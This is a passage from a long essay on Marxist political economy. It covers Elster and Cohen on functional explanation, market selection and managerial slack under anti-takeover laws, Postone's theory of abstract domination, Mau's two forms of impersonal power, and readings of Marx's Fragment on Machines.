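Marx observed, for example, that the medieval Catholic Church strengthened its rule by choosing its clergy from the best brains in the land, whatever their birth. The consequence law is then that rulers recruit able people from the lower classes (A) whenever doing so would give them a firmer hold on power (B). This law may well be false, but it is at least a proper claim, because evidence can count against it. In 1781 the French monarchy restricted most officers' commissions to men with four generations of noble ancestors, even though it arguably needed the support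 of ambitious commoners.

### What Elster required

Elster attacked functional explanation in a 1980 review of Cohen's book, in a longer article in 1982 and in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985). Theory and Society's *Volume 11, Issue 4* (1982) printed the second of these with Cohen's reply. Elster had already set out what a valid functional explanation would need. A pattern of behaviour X is explained by its function Y for a group Z only if

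1. Y is an effect of X;
2. Y benefits Z;
3. the people who produce X do not intend Y;
4. the members of Z do not recognise that X causes Y;
5. Y maintains X through a feedback loop that passes through Z.

The third and fourth conditions exclude cases where people see a benefit and aim at it, which Elster classed as intentional explanations. The fifth condition is the most important, and he thought Marxists hardly ever met it.

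A Marxist might explain the Factory Acts by saying that Parliament limited the working day because capital needed workers who were not worn out by forty. The first two conditions may hold, since employers probably benefited from a healthier workforce. But the factory workers and Tory politicians behind the Ten Hours Act did not act because of that benefit. Owners who prospered under the law later stopped fighting it, so the benefit may help explain why the law lasted, but not why Parliament passed it.

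Elster also complained that Marxists could fit a function to almost anything. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 (2004)*, a set of notes from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's seminar, summarises how this works for state policy. If a policy helps individual capitalists, Marxists can say it serves their profits. If it restrains them, it serves the long-term interest of their class, and if it harms the class, it serves "Capital" by making the system look legitimate. No policy could then count as evidence against the theory.

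The last of these three moves treats capital as an agent. Elster's example is the claim that when wages rise, new inventions tend to save labour because fewer jobs mean lower wages, which is in the interest of capital. But capital, he wrote, is "not a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move". A spinner might have to choose between a machine that saves ten shillings a week in wages and one that saves ten shillings a week in coal. He gains the same from either, and although only the first helps to hold down wages across the district, his mill is too small for him to notice the effect. Employers could in principle agree to favour labour-saving machines, but Elster pointed out that nobody had suggested they did.

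### Knowing that before knowing how

Cohen replied that people can know that one thing explains another without knowing how. A child who sees someone strike a match knows why it lit, but may know nothing about friction or oxygen. Naturalists before Darwin could be right that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly, although nobody could yet describe natural selection. Cohen admitted that no one had given a good account of the mechanisms behind Marx's theory of history. He called for research on them, but did not think people had to wait for the results before accepting the theory.

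By 1986 Elster had conceded, in his essay in Roemer's collection, that Cohen's argument was "hard to fault" in principle. His remaining objections were mostly practical. He argued that a law needs many instances, and the rise of capitalism is the only case of its kind. He also argued that no one could say when capitalist ownership first became the best arrangement for raising productivity, or when it will stop being so.

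An attitude can also appear regularly where it is useful without its usefulness explaining it. Elster adapts a case from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the poor of ancient Greece and Rome resigned themselves to their position because it was psychologically easier than resenting it. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, and it appeared just where it was useful, in very unequal societies. This fits a consequence law, but severe inequality caused both the resignation and its usefulness.

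Cohen seems right that a functional explanation can be justified before its mechanism is known, and Elster seems right that the next step is to look for the mechanism. The match example works because people have seen hundreds of matches struck. No one has observed a comparable number of capitalist systems, so there is little independent evidence that a functional link holds, and finding the mechanism is the most promising way to get some.

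Elster also wanted the mechanism to consist of individuals' actions, in line with methodological individualism, the rule that social facts must be explained through the actions, beliefs and circumstances of individuals. Spectre's *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023) calls this rule a dogma and the movement's approach reductionist. But a person can reject the rule and still ask what links a benefit to the behaviour that supposedly depends on it.

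### How selection can do the work

*Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* quotes a 1982 passage in which Elster has no objection to functional explanations of firms' market behaviour whose mechanism is competition that works like natural selection. This mechanism removes actors whose behaviour is unfit, so the survivors look as if they had aimed at fitness. Wright adds in the notes that the process still runs through the choices of managers, buyers and sellers. The explanation is still functional because nobody need have chosen the successful feature for the sake of profit.

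The American economist Armen Alchian gave the classic version in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be after a day without knowing anything about their reasoning. In Alchian's view, firms that make a profit survive in the market, whether they made it through foresight, imitation or luck. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, even if its method is not the best possible.

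In 1964 another American economist, Sidney Winter, asked when this process would leave only firms that behave as profit-seekers would. For that to happen, firms must keep their habits long enough to make a difference. Profitable firms must grow, not just pay their owners more. Some firm must already have the profitable habit, as Weber had seen, and conditions must stay stable throughout.

Winter and Richard Nelson built a fuller theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In it, firms follow routines for setting prices, hiring and investing, and these settled practices play roughly the role of genes in biology. A firm whose profits fall too low looks for a better routine or copies one from a rival. Unlike birds' bones, routines can therefore change in response to trouble. Elster cited the book against anyone who took the comparison with natural selection too literally.

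Selection can have a large effect without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that all the spinners in a district earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. Thrifty owners, who start with a tenth of the district's capital, reinvest three-quarters of their profit, so their capital grows by 15 per cent a year. Easygoing owners reinvest a quarter, so their capital grows by 5 per cent.

| Years elapsed | Thrifty owners' share of capital | Share of all profit reinvested |
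|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 25 | 52% | 51% |
| 50 | 91% | 71% |

Every owner behaves exactly as he did at the start. Someone who looked only at the last column might wrongly conclude that the spinners had become greedier, or that capital's need for more investment had somehow produced it.

No one has been compelled yet, either. After 50 years an easygoing owner has more than eleven times his original capital, and is poor only by comparison. Compulsion begins when an owner's survival depends on the size of his capital, as Marx thought it did. Suppose the smallest mill that can match the going price requires half the easygoing owner's capital at the start, and that this minimum rises by 10 per cent a year. He falls below it in the fifteenth year. Until then he has slack, and he may not realise that it is running out.

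### Where selection fails

Selection takes time. If the thrifty owners' capital grew by 6 per cent a year instead of 15, they would need about 232 years to reach half of the total. Few industries last that long. Owners also die, and a thrifty one may leave his mill to an easygoing son, which restarts the process. A small competitive disadvantage can therefore persist for generations.

Protection from rivals weakens selection further. *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, a study of manufacturing plants in Colombia, found that after the government lowered tariffs, a plant's productivity had a larger effect on whether it closed.

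Elster doubted selection outside the market mainly because societies change too quickly. He compared adaptation to shooting at a moving target. Selection always pushes institutions towards what suits present conditions, because nobody is planning for future ones, so institutions may never catch up. Markets can have this problem too. Owners who borrow heavily to expand will take over a trade during a long boom, and may be the first to fail in the slump.

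The most serious limit of market selection is that it can explain why a surviving cotton mill reinvests most of its profit, but not why capitalism as a whole has features that would benefit employers in general. Selection needs a population in which some members do worse than others. There are many cotton mills but only one world economy, and no rival world economies have died out for lack of unemployed workers. States come closer to forming a population because they compete, but there are few great powers, and rivals seldom eliminate one.

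The two kinds of benefit can conflict. In the example of the two mills, selection would spread the twelve-hour day, although both owners made more money with a ten-hour day. So selection supports Marx's claim that competition coerces each capitalist, but not the idea that capital gets what it needs.

### Managers who no longer fear a takeover

Changes in American company law gave economists a rare chance to measure how much slack firms have. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires enough shares to take control of a company against its managers' wishes, and often dismisses them. Fear of this should make managers put profit first. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed business combination laws, which barred a hostile buyer, for three to five years, from merging with the company or selling its assets. Buyers often relied on such sales to pay their debts, so the laws made takeovers harder to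 finance.

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used the laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear. A company gets its protection from the state where it is registered, which may be far from its factories. Suppose two factories in New York belong to different companies, one registered in Delaware and the other in California. Delaware passed its law in 1988 and California passed none. Both factories face the same local economy, so if they begin to differ after 1988, the law is a likely cause. The study made such comparisons across about 224,000 yearly manufacturing plant records from 1976 to 1995.

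Production workers' wages rose by about 1 per cent in the protected companies, and white-collar wages by about 4 per cent. In an earlier study, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, the same economists had put the average gain at about $500 a year. In a normal year about 9 per cent of plants closed or changed hands, and the laws reduced this by roughly two percentage points. But managers also opened or bought fewer plants, by a similar amount, so their companies did not grow. The return on capital, which averaged 21 per cent, fell by 0.8 percentage points.

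Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager prefers a quiet life to building an empire. Closing a plant means facing angry workers, opening one is hard work, and higher pay can prevent conflict with workers. These managers had some slack and used it, but not to do anything very different. The figures measure only what managers did with a little extra protection, so their total slack may have been larger.

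Competition for customers seems to matter more than the threat of takeover. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, studied the same 30 laws but grouped industries by how far a few firms dominated sales. Profit before depreciation averaged 7.4 per cent of a company's assets. After the laws it fell by 1.5 percentage points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and by only 0.1 in the least concentrated fifth. Wages and overhead costs rose only where competition was weak. Managers in the competitive industries had gained the same legal protection, but competition apparently kept them from relaxing.

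Both studies depend on the laws having made a difference, and legal scholars doubt that they did. Catan and Kahan (2014), in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, argue that companies already had a stronger defence in the poison pill, which lets a board dilute a hostile buyer's shares. They also found that the finance studies made mistakes about when states passed their laws and which companies the laws covered.

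Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, also question the dates. Thirty-eight states had strict takeover laws until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982, so many of the "unprotected" years before the new laws were years of strong protection. Karpoff and Wittry re-examined seven results from this literature, including the effect on profits, and four became statistically insignificant once they allowed for such complications. For five of the seven, the effect came mainly from firms that had lobbied for the laws, which may already have been in difficulty. These findings make the size of the effects doubtful, though Baker reports that they still think takeover laws gave firms some extra protection. The contrast between competitive and concentrated industries is harder to dismiss, because an error in the dates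 would not obviously produce it, but it rests on the same laws.

### Which firms survive

Evidence on closures avoids these legal difficulties, but most surveys record a plant's revenue and not its prices, so a plant that charges a lot can look efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries such as ready-mixed concrete and white bread, where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Plants were less likely to close if they made more from the same inputs or if demand for their goods was strong, and demand mattered more. Selection favours profit, so an inefficient plant with loyal customers or only distant rivals may outlast an efficient one. Its owner has slack that no measure of efficiency would reveal.

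Competition may also change how firms behave without eliminating many of them. Backus (2014) asked why concrete plants are more productive in competitive markets. If selection were the reason, inefficient plants should close faster there or lose more business to efficient ones. He found no evidence that they did. Plants seemed to become more productive when they faced more competition. This suggests that managers often foresee and fear failure and respond before it happens, so their behaviour depends partly on what they believe about their rivals. Selection may still limit what firms can do.

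More recent research suggests that many large firms have profits to spare. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average markup of American listed companies, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. Part of the markup pays for research, software and marketing, and economists dispute how much, so a high markup doesn't prove that a firm could afford to behave differently. But the study also estimated that average profits rose from 1 per cent of sales to 8 per cent. Most of the increase in markups came from firms whose markups were already high, while the typical firm's hardly changed. If the estimates are right, competitive pressure has eased mainly for the companies at the top, and their smaller rivals may be nearly as constrained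 as before.

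## Postone's abstract domination and the treadmill of productivity, 1978–2018

In studies of markups and takeovers, compulsion comes from a firm's rivals, so a firm with weak rivals has slack. Moishe Postone, a historian at the University of Chicago, thought the compulsion had a deeper source in the role labour plays in holding a capitalist society together. He sketched this argument in articles from 1978 onwards, developed it in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), a rereading of Marx's later works, and defended it until his death in 2018.

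### A critique of labour

Postone argued against what he called traditional Marxism. His 2017 article *The Current Crisis and the Anachronism of Value* applies the label to any theory that explains capitalism essentially by private property, the market and the exploitation of one class by another. In such theories, labour creates wealth in every society, and the problem with capitalism is that the owners take part of the product. On this view, workers could fix the problem by taking over the factories and planning what they make.

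Postone objected that if the spinners took over Upper Mill and shared out its profit, they would still be doing factory work. They would mind the same machines and have to spin a pound of yarn in the time that other mills took. On his view, the takeover would change who gets the money but leave the domination in place. He wrote in 1978 that overcoming capitalism "must involve a transformation of the mode of production" as well as a change in distribution. Aufheben's *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination* (2007), a long and hostile review in a Brighton Marxist magazine, quotes the sentence.

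### How labour comes to rule people

Postone's theory starts from Marx's distinction between two kinds of wealth, material wealth and value. Material wealth is the quantity of useful things, which depends on knowledge, organisation and natural conditions as well as on work. Two coats keep two people warm however long they took to sew. Value depends only on the labour time that a coat normally requires. Postone argued that value exists only in capitalism, and that people could stop organising production around it. Many Marxists before him had read Marx as saying that labour is the source of wealth in every age.

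Marx distinguished two sides of labour, concrete and abstract. Concrete labour is a particular activity, such as weaving or baking, and people do it in every society. Postone gave abstract labour a meaning of his own, which is labour as a means of getting what others have made. A weaver in a capitalist town weaves to get bread, coal and a room from other people, not because she needs cloth, and baking would serve that purpose just as well.

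In most earlier societies, custom, kinship and rank determined who did which work and who received the product. In a 1995 paper, excerpted at length in Winn's *Postone on power, structure and agency*, Postone argued that in capitalism labour itself replaces these open ties as the main social bond. Strangers depend on one another because each has to work, or have others work for him, to obtain what the rest produce.

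Labour can connect people in this way only if some standard determines how much an hour's work counts. Postone therefore distinguishes two kinds of time. Concrete time depends on events, such as the movement of the sun or the change of seasons. Abstract time consists of equal units, whatever happens in them. Socially necessary labour time turns those units into a standard. Producers create this standard together through how they work, but each of them faces it as an outside demand. Postone calls this the domination of people by time.

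The last step is capital, the process of turning money into more money. This process has no natural end because value is purely a quantity. A town can have enough cloth, but no amount of value is obviously the right place to stop. Postone thought that G. W. F. Hegel's description of Spirit, a subject that drives history by unfolding its own logic, was true only of capital. *Reconfiguring Historical Time*, an introduction to Postone's work, explains that this subject is blind. Unlike a mind, it has no knowledge or purpose, but it moves in one direction, towards higher productivity.

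In abstract domination, people's own labour creates impersonal standards and pressures that then compel them, with no person or group in command. The 1995 paper says that it "applies to capitalists as well as workers", despite their great differences in power and wealth. An owner has to get his goods made at the going speed and has to aim at surplus value, whatever he would prefer. He can still give his workers orders, but Postone claims that he doesn't choose what those orders are ultimately for.

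### The treadmill in yards and pence

Postone took his main example from the first chapter of *Capital*, in which the power loom doubles a weaver's speed. Winn, in *Real subsumption*, quotes a 2012 version of it without prices, so the prices here are added. If handloom weavers make two yards of cloth an hour and an hour of average labour adds sixpence of value, a yard is worth threepence, leaving out the cost of yarn and looms. One mill then installs power looms and makes four yards an hour. Most cloth still comes from handlooms, so a yard is still worth threepence, and an hour's work in that mill counts for twelvepence.

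Once power looms are in general use, weaving a yard of cloth takes a quarter of an hour instead of half an hour. The value of a yard falls to one and a half pence, so the four yards made in an hour are worth sixpence, the same as the two yards made in an hour before.

| | Yards per hour | Value per yard | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weavers on handlooms | 2 | 3 pence | 6 pence |
| The first mill with power looms | 4 | 3 pence | 12 pence |
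| All mills with power looms | 4 | 1½ pence | 6 pence |
| A weaver who keeps the handloom | 2 | 1½ pence | 3 pence |

There is now twice as much cloth, and a yard sells for half as much, so an hour's work is worth the same as before. But four yards an hour, once an exceptional speed, is now the minimum, and the handloom weaver has to work two hours for what counts as one. If speeds had doubled ten times instead of once, an hour would yield 2,048 yards, still worth sixpence. Postone called this the treadmill effect. In a 1982 article with Barbara Brick, which Winn quotes in *The treadmill of capitalism*, he wrote that capitalism "must constantly accumulate to stand still".

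Postone describes the same movement as Marx's example of the 24 articles, but Marx was following the employer's profit, while Postone follows how much work is expected in an hour. An hour is still sixty minutes, but a worker has to get more done in it. Postone calls this forward movement of the standard "historical time."

Owners as a group can still gain if workers' necessities become cheaper, but each further gain is harder to make. In Marx's twelve-hour day, six hours cover wages and six are surplus. To raise the surplus to seven hours, the trades that supply workers must become 20 per cent more productive, so that five hours cover the same wages. To raise it from ten hours to eleven, productivity must double, so that one hour covers what two did before. Raising the surplus from six hours to eleven, a gain of 83 per cent, requires a sixfold rise in productivity.

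Postone blamed this pattern for much of the environmental damage. The use of raw materials tends to follow the quantity of goods, which grows far faster than the surplus owners seek. He suggested that growth would take a different course if people simply wanted more goods.

Postone also thought the treadmill explained why generations of labour-saving machines had saved so little labour. English workers fought for a ten-hour day in the 1840s and later for eight hours, but in the United States, he said, the trend had reversed since 1973, with many people working longer while others could not find enough work. This evidence is mixed, because a cut from twelve hours to eight frees a third of the working day. Postone is right that this is small compared with the growth in output per hour, but people have also taken much of the gain as better food, housing and medicine. We can't infer from the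 treadmill how much of this they would have chosen if they could have had shorter hours instead.

American manufacturing seems a better illustration of Postone's theory, but it would also fit any other theory in which higher productivity lowers prices. Postone notes in the 2017 article that manufacturing's share of national output was about the same as in 1965, although the number of jobs had fallen. This is true at constant prices. At current prices the share fell by more than half, because manufactured goods became much cheaper relative to other things. Fewer people made more goods, and the goods were worth relatively less, as Postone's theory would lead one to expect.

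### A country without private owners

Postone's theory let him call the Soviet Union capitalist without identifying a capitalist class there. In an interview with Selcuk (2005), *Critical Theory of Capitalism Today*, he described it as one variety of state-centred capitalism. The state had changed who owned the factories and had built up national capital rapidly and brutally, but people still lived by factory labour. He cited as evidence that the Soviet Union rose and declined together with the state-managed economies of the West, which ran into crisis in the early 1970s. He dated the Soviet decline from that decade, before the arms race intensified in the 1980s. If he is right, military pressure contributed less to the Soviet Union's end than Cliff's followers believed.

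The shared timing is suggestive, but Aufheben complain with some justice that Postone's book never examines the Soviet economy. That economy fits his theory badly in two ways. Loss-making factories could stay open, so nothing enforced the standard that drives the treadmill. Planners also set targets in tons of coal and steel, which are quantities of material wealth, and Postone had said that production for material wealth would take a different course.

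Postone's account of labour as a social bond fits the Soviet Union better, since most citizens had to earn a wage to get what others made. But access to goods also depended heavily on rank, because officials had special shops and employers often allocated housing. The Soviet case therefore supports his warning that a change of owner can leave working life much as it was, but it is weak evidence that value ruled the country.

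Postone saw signs of the same constraint on elected governments. In a 2006 essay, which Winn also excerpts, he observed that Western governments of every party expanded the welfare state in the 1950s and 1960s and later cut it back. He concluded that the dynamics of capital limit what politicians can decide. He may well be right, but governments also copy one another, and the slowdown and oil shocks of the 1970s affected all of them at once. The pattern shows that the cause was larger than party politics, but not that it was value.

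### Which people?

Most Marxist critics have objected that the theory neglects class. In a 2004 symposium in *Historical Materialism* (volume 12, issue 3), Werner Bonefeld called it a "Courageous but Unsuccessful Attempt to Banish the Class Antagonism". Christopher Arthur, another contributor, asked which "people" Postone meant when he said that abstract domination rules them: "Industrialists? Bureaucrats? Bishops?"

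Aufheben give the fullest version of the argument. Marx opens *Capital* with producers who own their tools and exchange what they make, because this is the simplest case. A shoemaker like this really does work to get other people's goods. Marx later turns to workers who own neither the tools nor the shoes and sell their capacity to work because they have nothing else to sell. According to Aufheben, Postone took his idea of labour from the shoemaker, applied it to everyone, and declared property and class inessential. They add that this is how capitalism looks to a small shopkeeper, who has no boss and feels only the pressure of the market.

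Part of the objection is about words. A mill hand who spends her wage on bread is also using her labour to get what others have made. But Aufheben are right that the theory doesn't explain why she has to do this when the owner could sell the mill and stop. Even if both have to weave at four yards an hour, they aren't under the same compulsion, because only the owner can escape it.

Postone answered some of these points in Hamza and Ruda (2016), *An interview with Moishe Postone*. He held that capitalism shapes what classes fight about, though he did not deny that they fight. Early factory workers resisted the discipline of the clock. Within a few generations they were fighting over the length of the working day, having accepted the clock as the measure of work. Postone also rejected a complaint by Michael Heinrich, whose 2004 critique was titled "Too Much Production", according to The Charnel-House's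 *Moishe Postone, 1942–2018* (2018). He replied that Heinrich had misunderstood what Marx meant by production, which was the source of capitalism's historical movement and not merely the place where people make things and employers exploit them.

Postone also had a political reason for resisting the idea that a group is in charge. People who suffer from an impersonal process tend to look for a culprit, and he thought the Nazis had treated Jews as the embodiment of capital's abstract power. He saw a milder form of the same mistake in movements that blamed banks or trade deals for the loss of industrial jobs. This danger is real, but someone can say that mill owners have power over mill hands without believing that mill owners control the world.

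### What competition alone can explain

The treadmill also depends on a contested theory of value, and even Marxists disagree about Postone's version. Marxist-Humanist Initiative's *Postone's "Resolution" of Marx's Imaginary Contradiction* objects to his concept of abstract labour, citing passages where Marx uses the term to mean simply the expenditure of human labour power. Arthur thinks Postone should have put money before abstract labour in the explanation, because only money makes different kinds of work comparable. *Reconfiguring Historical Time* replies that money existed in earlier societies without having this effect, so something about labour in capitalism must account for it.

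For a reader outside these debates, the bigger difficulty is that the central result is true by definition. If one measures value in hours of average labour, an hour of average labour always counts as an hour of value, however much cloth it produces. Evidence can test only the further claim that this quantity governs what firms do.

Much of the treadmill argument holds without the concept of value, assuming only that mills compete. As with the 24 articles, an owner whose costs are above the new price must adopt the better method or close, whatever determines the price. *Reconfiguring Historical Time* itself explains the treadmill this way.

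But competition alone doesn't guarantee that an hour's work returns to its old value, and it gives labour no more importance than coal. It also doesn't imply that people must go on working as productivity rises. That claim is the most distinctive part of Postone's theory, and it depends on the concept of value.

An owner without competitors is a harder case for Postone. If one man owned every loom in a country that neither imported nor exported cloth, he could respond to the invention of a faster loom by halving his workers' hours, doubling his output or not using it at all. He might still want more surplus, but no rival would ruin him if he didn't pursue it. Aufheben criticise Postone for turning "competition on the market" into an abstraction, which he calls the "reconstitution" of labour time. This criticism matters because competition makes owners obey the labour-time standard. Without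 competition, the theory describes a direction that production might take, but not what would happen to an owner who refused to follow it.

### Two relations where Postone saw one

The Danish philosopher Søren Mau kept the idea of impersonal power and put class and competition back into it. In *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, whose title is a phrase from Marx, Mau (2021) argues that this compulsion is a distinct form of power that can't be reduced to violence or ideology. If a mill hand can't eat without a wage, nobody has to threaten her or persuade her that work is noble.

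*Mute Compulsion* (Mau 2019), a thesis that later became a book, has separate chapters on vertical power, between classes, and horizontal power, between competitors. A review of *Mute Compulsion* explains that Mau was correcting value-form theorists, who, like Postone, begin with value and describe it as dominating everyone. In Mau's view, they neglect the relations of class and competition that make this domination possible.

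The distinction makes several earlier cases easier to describe. The single owner of all the looms has escaped horizontal pressure, but his workers still need the wage he pays. Spinners who own their mill have no vertical relation, but they must match other mills and may have to impose long hours on themselves. The Soviet government kept the vertical relation in full and faced no competing firms at home, though it faced rival states abroad. Each kind of power can therefore change while the other stays the same, which is hard to see if both are called abstract domination.

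Mau still thinks the two belong together. In *The Despotism of Subsumption*, a 2023 extract from the book, he calls the boss's authority "merely the form of appearance of the impersonal power of capital". "Merely" seems too strong. Competition may determine that a mill needs a fast loom, but rarely which weaver the foreman shouts at. The Nation's 2023 review of the book says that capitalists are often just as subject to necessity as everyone else. That may be true of the horizontal pressure on a small firm, but vertical power puts the owner and his workers in different positions.

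### Who could end it

Traditional Marxists expected the working class to overthrow capitalism. Postone thought industrial workers were part of capitalism, since their labour creates value, and that a better society would abolish their kind of work. This left him with no obvious group to overthrow the system. Aufheben argue that he described a system so closed that no one inside it could come to want anything else. Even *Reconfiguring Historical Time*, which is sympathetic, says it is unclear what sort of political action his theory calls for.

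Postone argued that capitalism creates the possibility of its own replacement. The treadmill builds up scientific knowledge and productive power, which could let people live with far less work. He told Hamza and Ruda that change would come, if it came, from people who saw the gap between their lives and what this knowledge now made possible. He rejected any return to village life or to full industrial employment. A workers' movement could help, but it would have to defend workers' interests while also questioning whether people should go on being workers in the present sense. This account leaves open who would join such a movement and how they would win. Postone suggested that a theorist's main use might be to show which approaches would fail.

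Postone did not expect capitalism to collapse by itself. *A Contradiction between Matter and Form* summarises the opposing argument of the German theorist Robert Kurz, who thought capital would destroy itself by continually eliminating the labour it depends on. Postone agreed that labour was becoming less and less necessary for making things, but compared capital's limit to a line that a curve approaches and never reaches. As long as wealth takes the form of value, he argued, capital needs labour however productive it becomes. The possibility of less work for everyone then appears in a distorted form, in which people themselves become superfluous, rather than only their labour, and face unemployment or insecure jobs.

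In Postone's theory, the domination consists of human labour. Working people produce the standard that compels them, and capital is their past labour used to absorb more of it. If human labour ceased to matter in production, there would be no socially necessary labour time for anyone to meet, and abstract domination in his sense should weaken and eventually disappear. Competition could continue, because an owner whose looms ran without weavers could still lose customers to another whose looms ran faster.

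## Marx's Fragment on Machines and the readings of full automation, 1964–2026

In early 1858, Marx considered what would happen if human labour ceased to matter much in production. The passage, about twenty pages of the *Grundrisse*, is now called the *Fragment on Machines*. The *Grundrisse* notebooks were first published in Moscow between 1939 and 1941 and attracted little attention for the next two decades. The Fragment's influence began in Italy, where the journal *Quaderni Rossi* published a translation in 1964. Some later readers have used it to argue that automation will end capitalism, while others have asked whether capital could continue without human beings.

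### The watchman beside the machine

The results a craftsman gets from a tool depend on his skill. Marx observes that in an automatic factory the skill is built into the machine, while the worker feeds it, watches it and prevents stoppages. She need not understand the science behind the machine's design, and she experiences that science as a power belonging to her employer.

Marx thought that this science came from society as a whole and that capital acquired it free of charge. He used the phrase "general intellect", which occurs only once in the Fragment, for social knowledge that has become a direct force of production. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the idea to the socialist William Thompson, who argued in 1824 that knowledge could be turned against workers once machines had separated it from them.

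As industry develops, Marx continues, output depends less on how long people work and more on science and technology. The worker steps aside from production and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Labour time then stops being a good measure of wealth, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". Marx calls capital a moving contradiction because it reduces the labour needed for each product as far as possible, yet labour time remains its measure of wealth.

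Marx hoped that free time would become the new measure of wealth, and quoted an 1821 pamphlet's claim that a nation is truly rich when it works six hours a day instead of twelve. He wrote that workers would have to take control of their own surplus labour, so he didn't expect machines alone to bring this about.

Much of the Fragment is about fixed capital, meaning machines and buildings that stay in use through many rounds of production, and *Marx against Marx* argues that this is its main subject. An idle machine loses value without passing any on to a product. The more an owner has invested in machinery, the more he loses by stopping it, and Marx describes continuous production as an "externally compelling condition". Automation may make the owner less dependent on skilled workers, but it also makes it harder for him to stop production.

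### From the factory to the general intellect

The Italians who took up the Fragment belonged to a Marxist movement called workerism (*operaismo*), which studied capitalism from the factory workers' point of view. Raniero Panzieri, one of its founders, denied in 1961 that technology was neutral. Mario Tronti argued in 1964 that capitalist development responds to workers' struggles. If he was right, an owner may automate because his workers resist him, even if none of his rivals has.

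Pasquinelli's *Vectors for Workers* (2025) describes another workerist study, in which Romano Alquati investigated the Olivetti computer factory together with its workers. Alquati concluded that the workers constantly produced information by making small judgements and measurements, and that management appropriated some of this knowledge to control production.

According to *General Intellect*, an entry in the philosophy journal *Krisis*, workerists began to see the general intellect as a possible source of new opposition to capital in the 1970s. Antonio Negri centred his interpretation of Marx on the *Grundrisse* in *Marx beyond Marx* (1979).

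Paolo Virno then redefined the general intellect, which Marx had located in machinery. In *General intellect*, published on Generation Online, Virno argues that much of it cannot become fixed capital because it exists only in people's dealings with one another. It includes imagination, ethical inclinations and ways of speaking. A team of nurses, for example, knows things that no single nurse could write down. This approach is known as post-operaismo.

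Negri and Michael Hardt concluded that if the main productive force is already in workers' heads and conversations, an employer may contribute little to production, and hours worked may be a poor measure of what anyone adds. In 2017 they urged people to take over fixed capital, including digital technology, instead of rejecting it. The feminist Silvia Federici was less hopeful, pointing out that machines had barely automated housework and care.

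Two later books brought the idea that technology could end capitalism to a wider public. In *Postcapitalism* (2015), Paul Mason argued that information goods tend to become free because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) predicted that automation, solar power and other technologies would make the necessities of life abundant. Mason and Bastani expected more from technology than Virno, who had stressed what machines could not absorb. But a company that controls access to the original can still charge a high price for copies, and cheap production doesn't determine who owns the machines.

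### What Marx left out of *Capital*

Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, argues that these readers built on a mistake that Marx later corrected. He finds a fault in each of the four steps of Marx's reasoning: direct labour disappears from production, so it stops being the main source of wealth, so labour time stops measuring wealth, so capitalism collapses.

The first step leaves out the cost of machines. An owner replaces workers only if the machine adds less to the cost of each product than it saves in wages, as in Luxemburg's example of the machine that took 80 hours to build. The second step equates useful things with value. Labour was never the only source of useful things, since soil and sunlight also help produce them.

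The third step is wrong because the time a worker spends at the machine is only part of the labour a product requires. Suppose a length of cloth takes one hour of weaving and three hours of earlier work to make its yarn and its share of the loom. In Marx's theory, its value is four hours. If a better loom cuts the weaving to six minutes and the earlier work stays the same, the value falls to three hours and six minutes. Labour time still measures the value, although the weaving now takes very little of it.

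On the last step, Heinrich says that even a real difficulty in measuring value would not explain why production should collapse. He thinks Marx overlooked this gap because Marx expected a revolution to follow the world economic crisis that had begun in 1857. In early 1858 Marx worried that his book would come too late. The crisis soon passed, and capitalism came out of it stronger.

In *Capital*, Marx treated the supposed contradiction as a riddle posed by the eighteenth-century French economist François Quesnay, who asked why manufacturers who care only about exchange value keep lowering the exchange value of their goods. Marx answered that they care about surplus value, which the maker of the 24 articles increased by cutting his price. When workers' necessities become cheaper, employers in general make a lasting gain, which Marx called relative surplus value.

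*Capital* keeps more of the Fragment's problem than Heinrich's account suggests, though he is right that capitalism can survive a great deal of automation without any failure of measurement. In the chapter on machinery, Marx compares 24 workers with two. If each of the 24 gives one hour of surplus labour a day, together they give 24 hours. Two workers on a twelve-hour day work only 24 hours between them, so they would have to work for nothing to provide the same surplus. If the workforce shrinks far enough, no increase in the surplus from each worker can make up for the loss. Marx thought this gave owners a motive to lengthen the working day. He didn't predict a collapse from it, but the limit remains for anyone who accepts that surplus value comes only from labour.

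### Knowledge work under command

A second objection is to the post-operaist belief, taken up by Mason, that knowledge work escapes measurement. *Beyond the Fragment* disputes this "crisis of measurability". It treats value as a social form that rests on antagonistic relations between people, so a change in the kind of work they do doesn't abolish it. For example, a designer may have ideas outside working hours, when nobody can time her, but she still has to sell her labour to pay the rent.

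Employers have also found many things to measure. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, reports that Amazon has used software to dismiss delivery workers who missed preset targets. He also cites research on universities in which AI helped staff produce more papers and paperwork and the amount expected of them rose, a pattern very close to Postone's treadmill.

Pasquinelli adds that AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, which gives them a common unit for tasks as different as writing an email and describing a picture. Some workers now have to buy tokens to do their jobs, and so pay to automate part of their own work.

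The measures may still be inaccurate. A university that counts papers, for example, may learn little about the quality of its research. Negri and Hardt could therefore be right that hours and output are poor measures of what a person contributes. But employers don't necessarily lose control as a result, because they can dismiss someone on the basis of a bad measure as easily as a good one.

### Can a machine create value?

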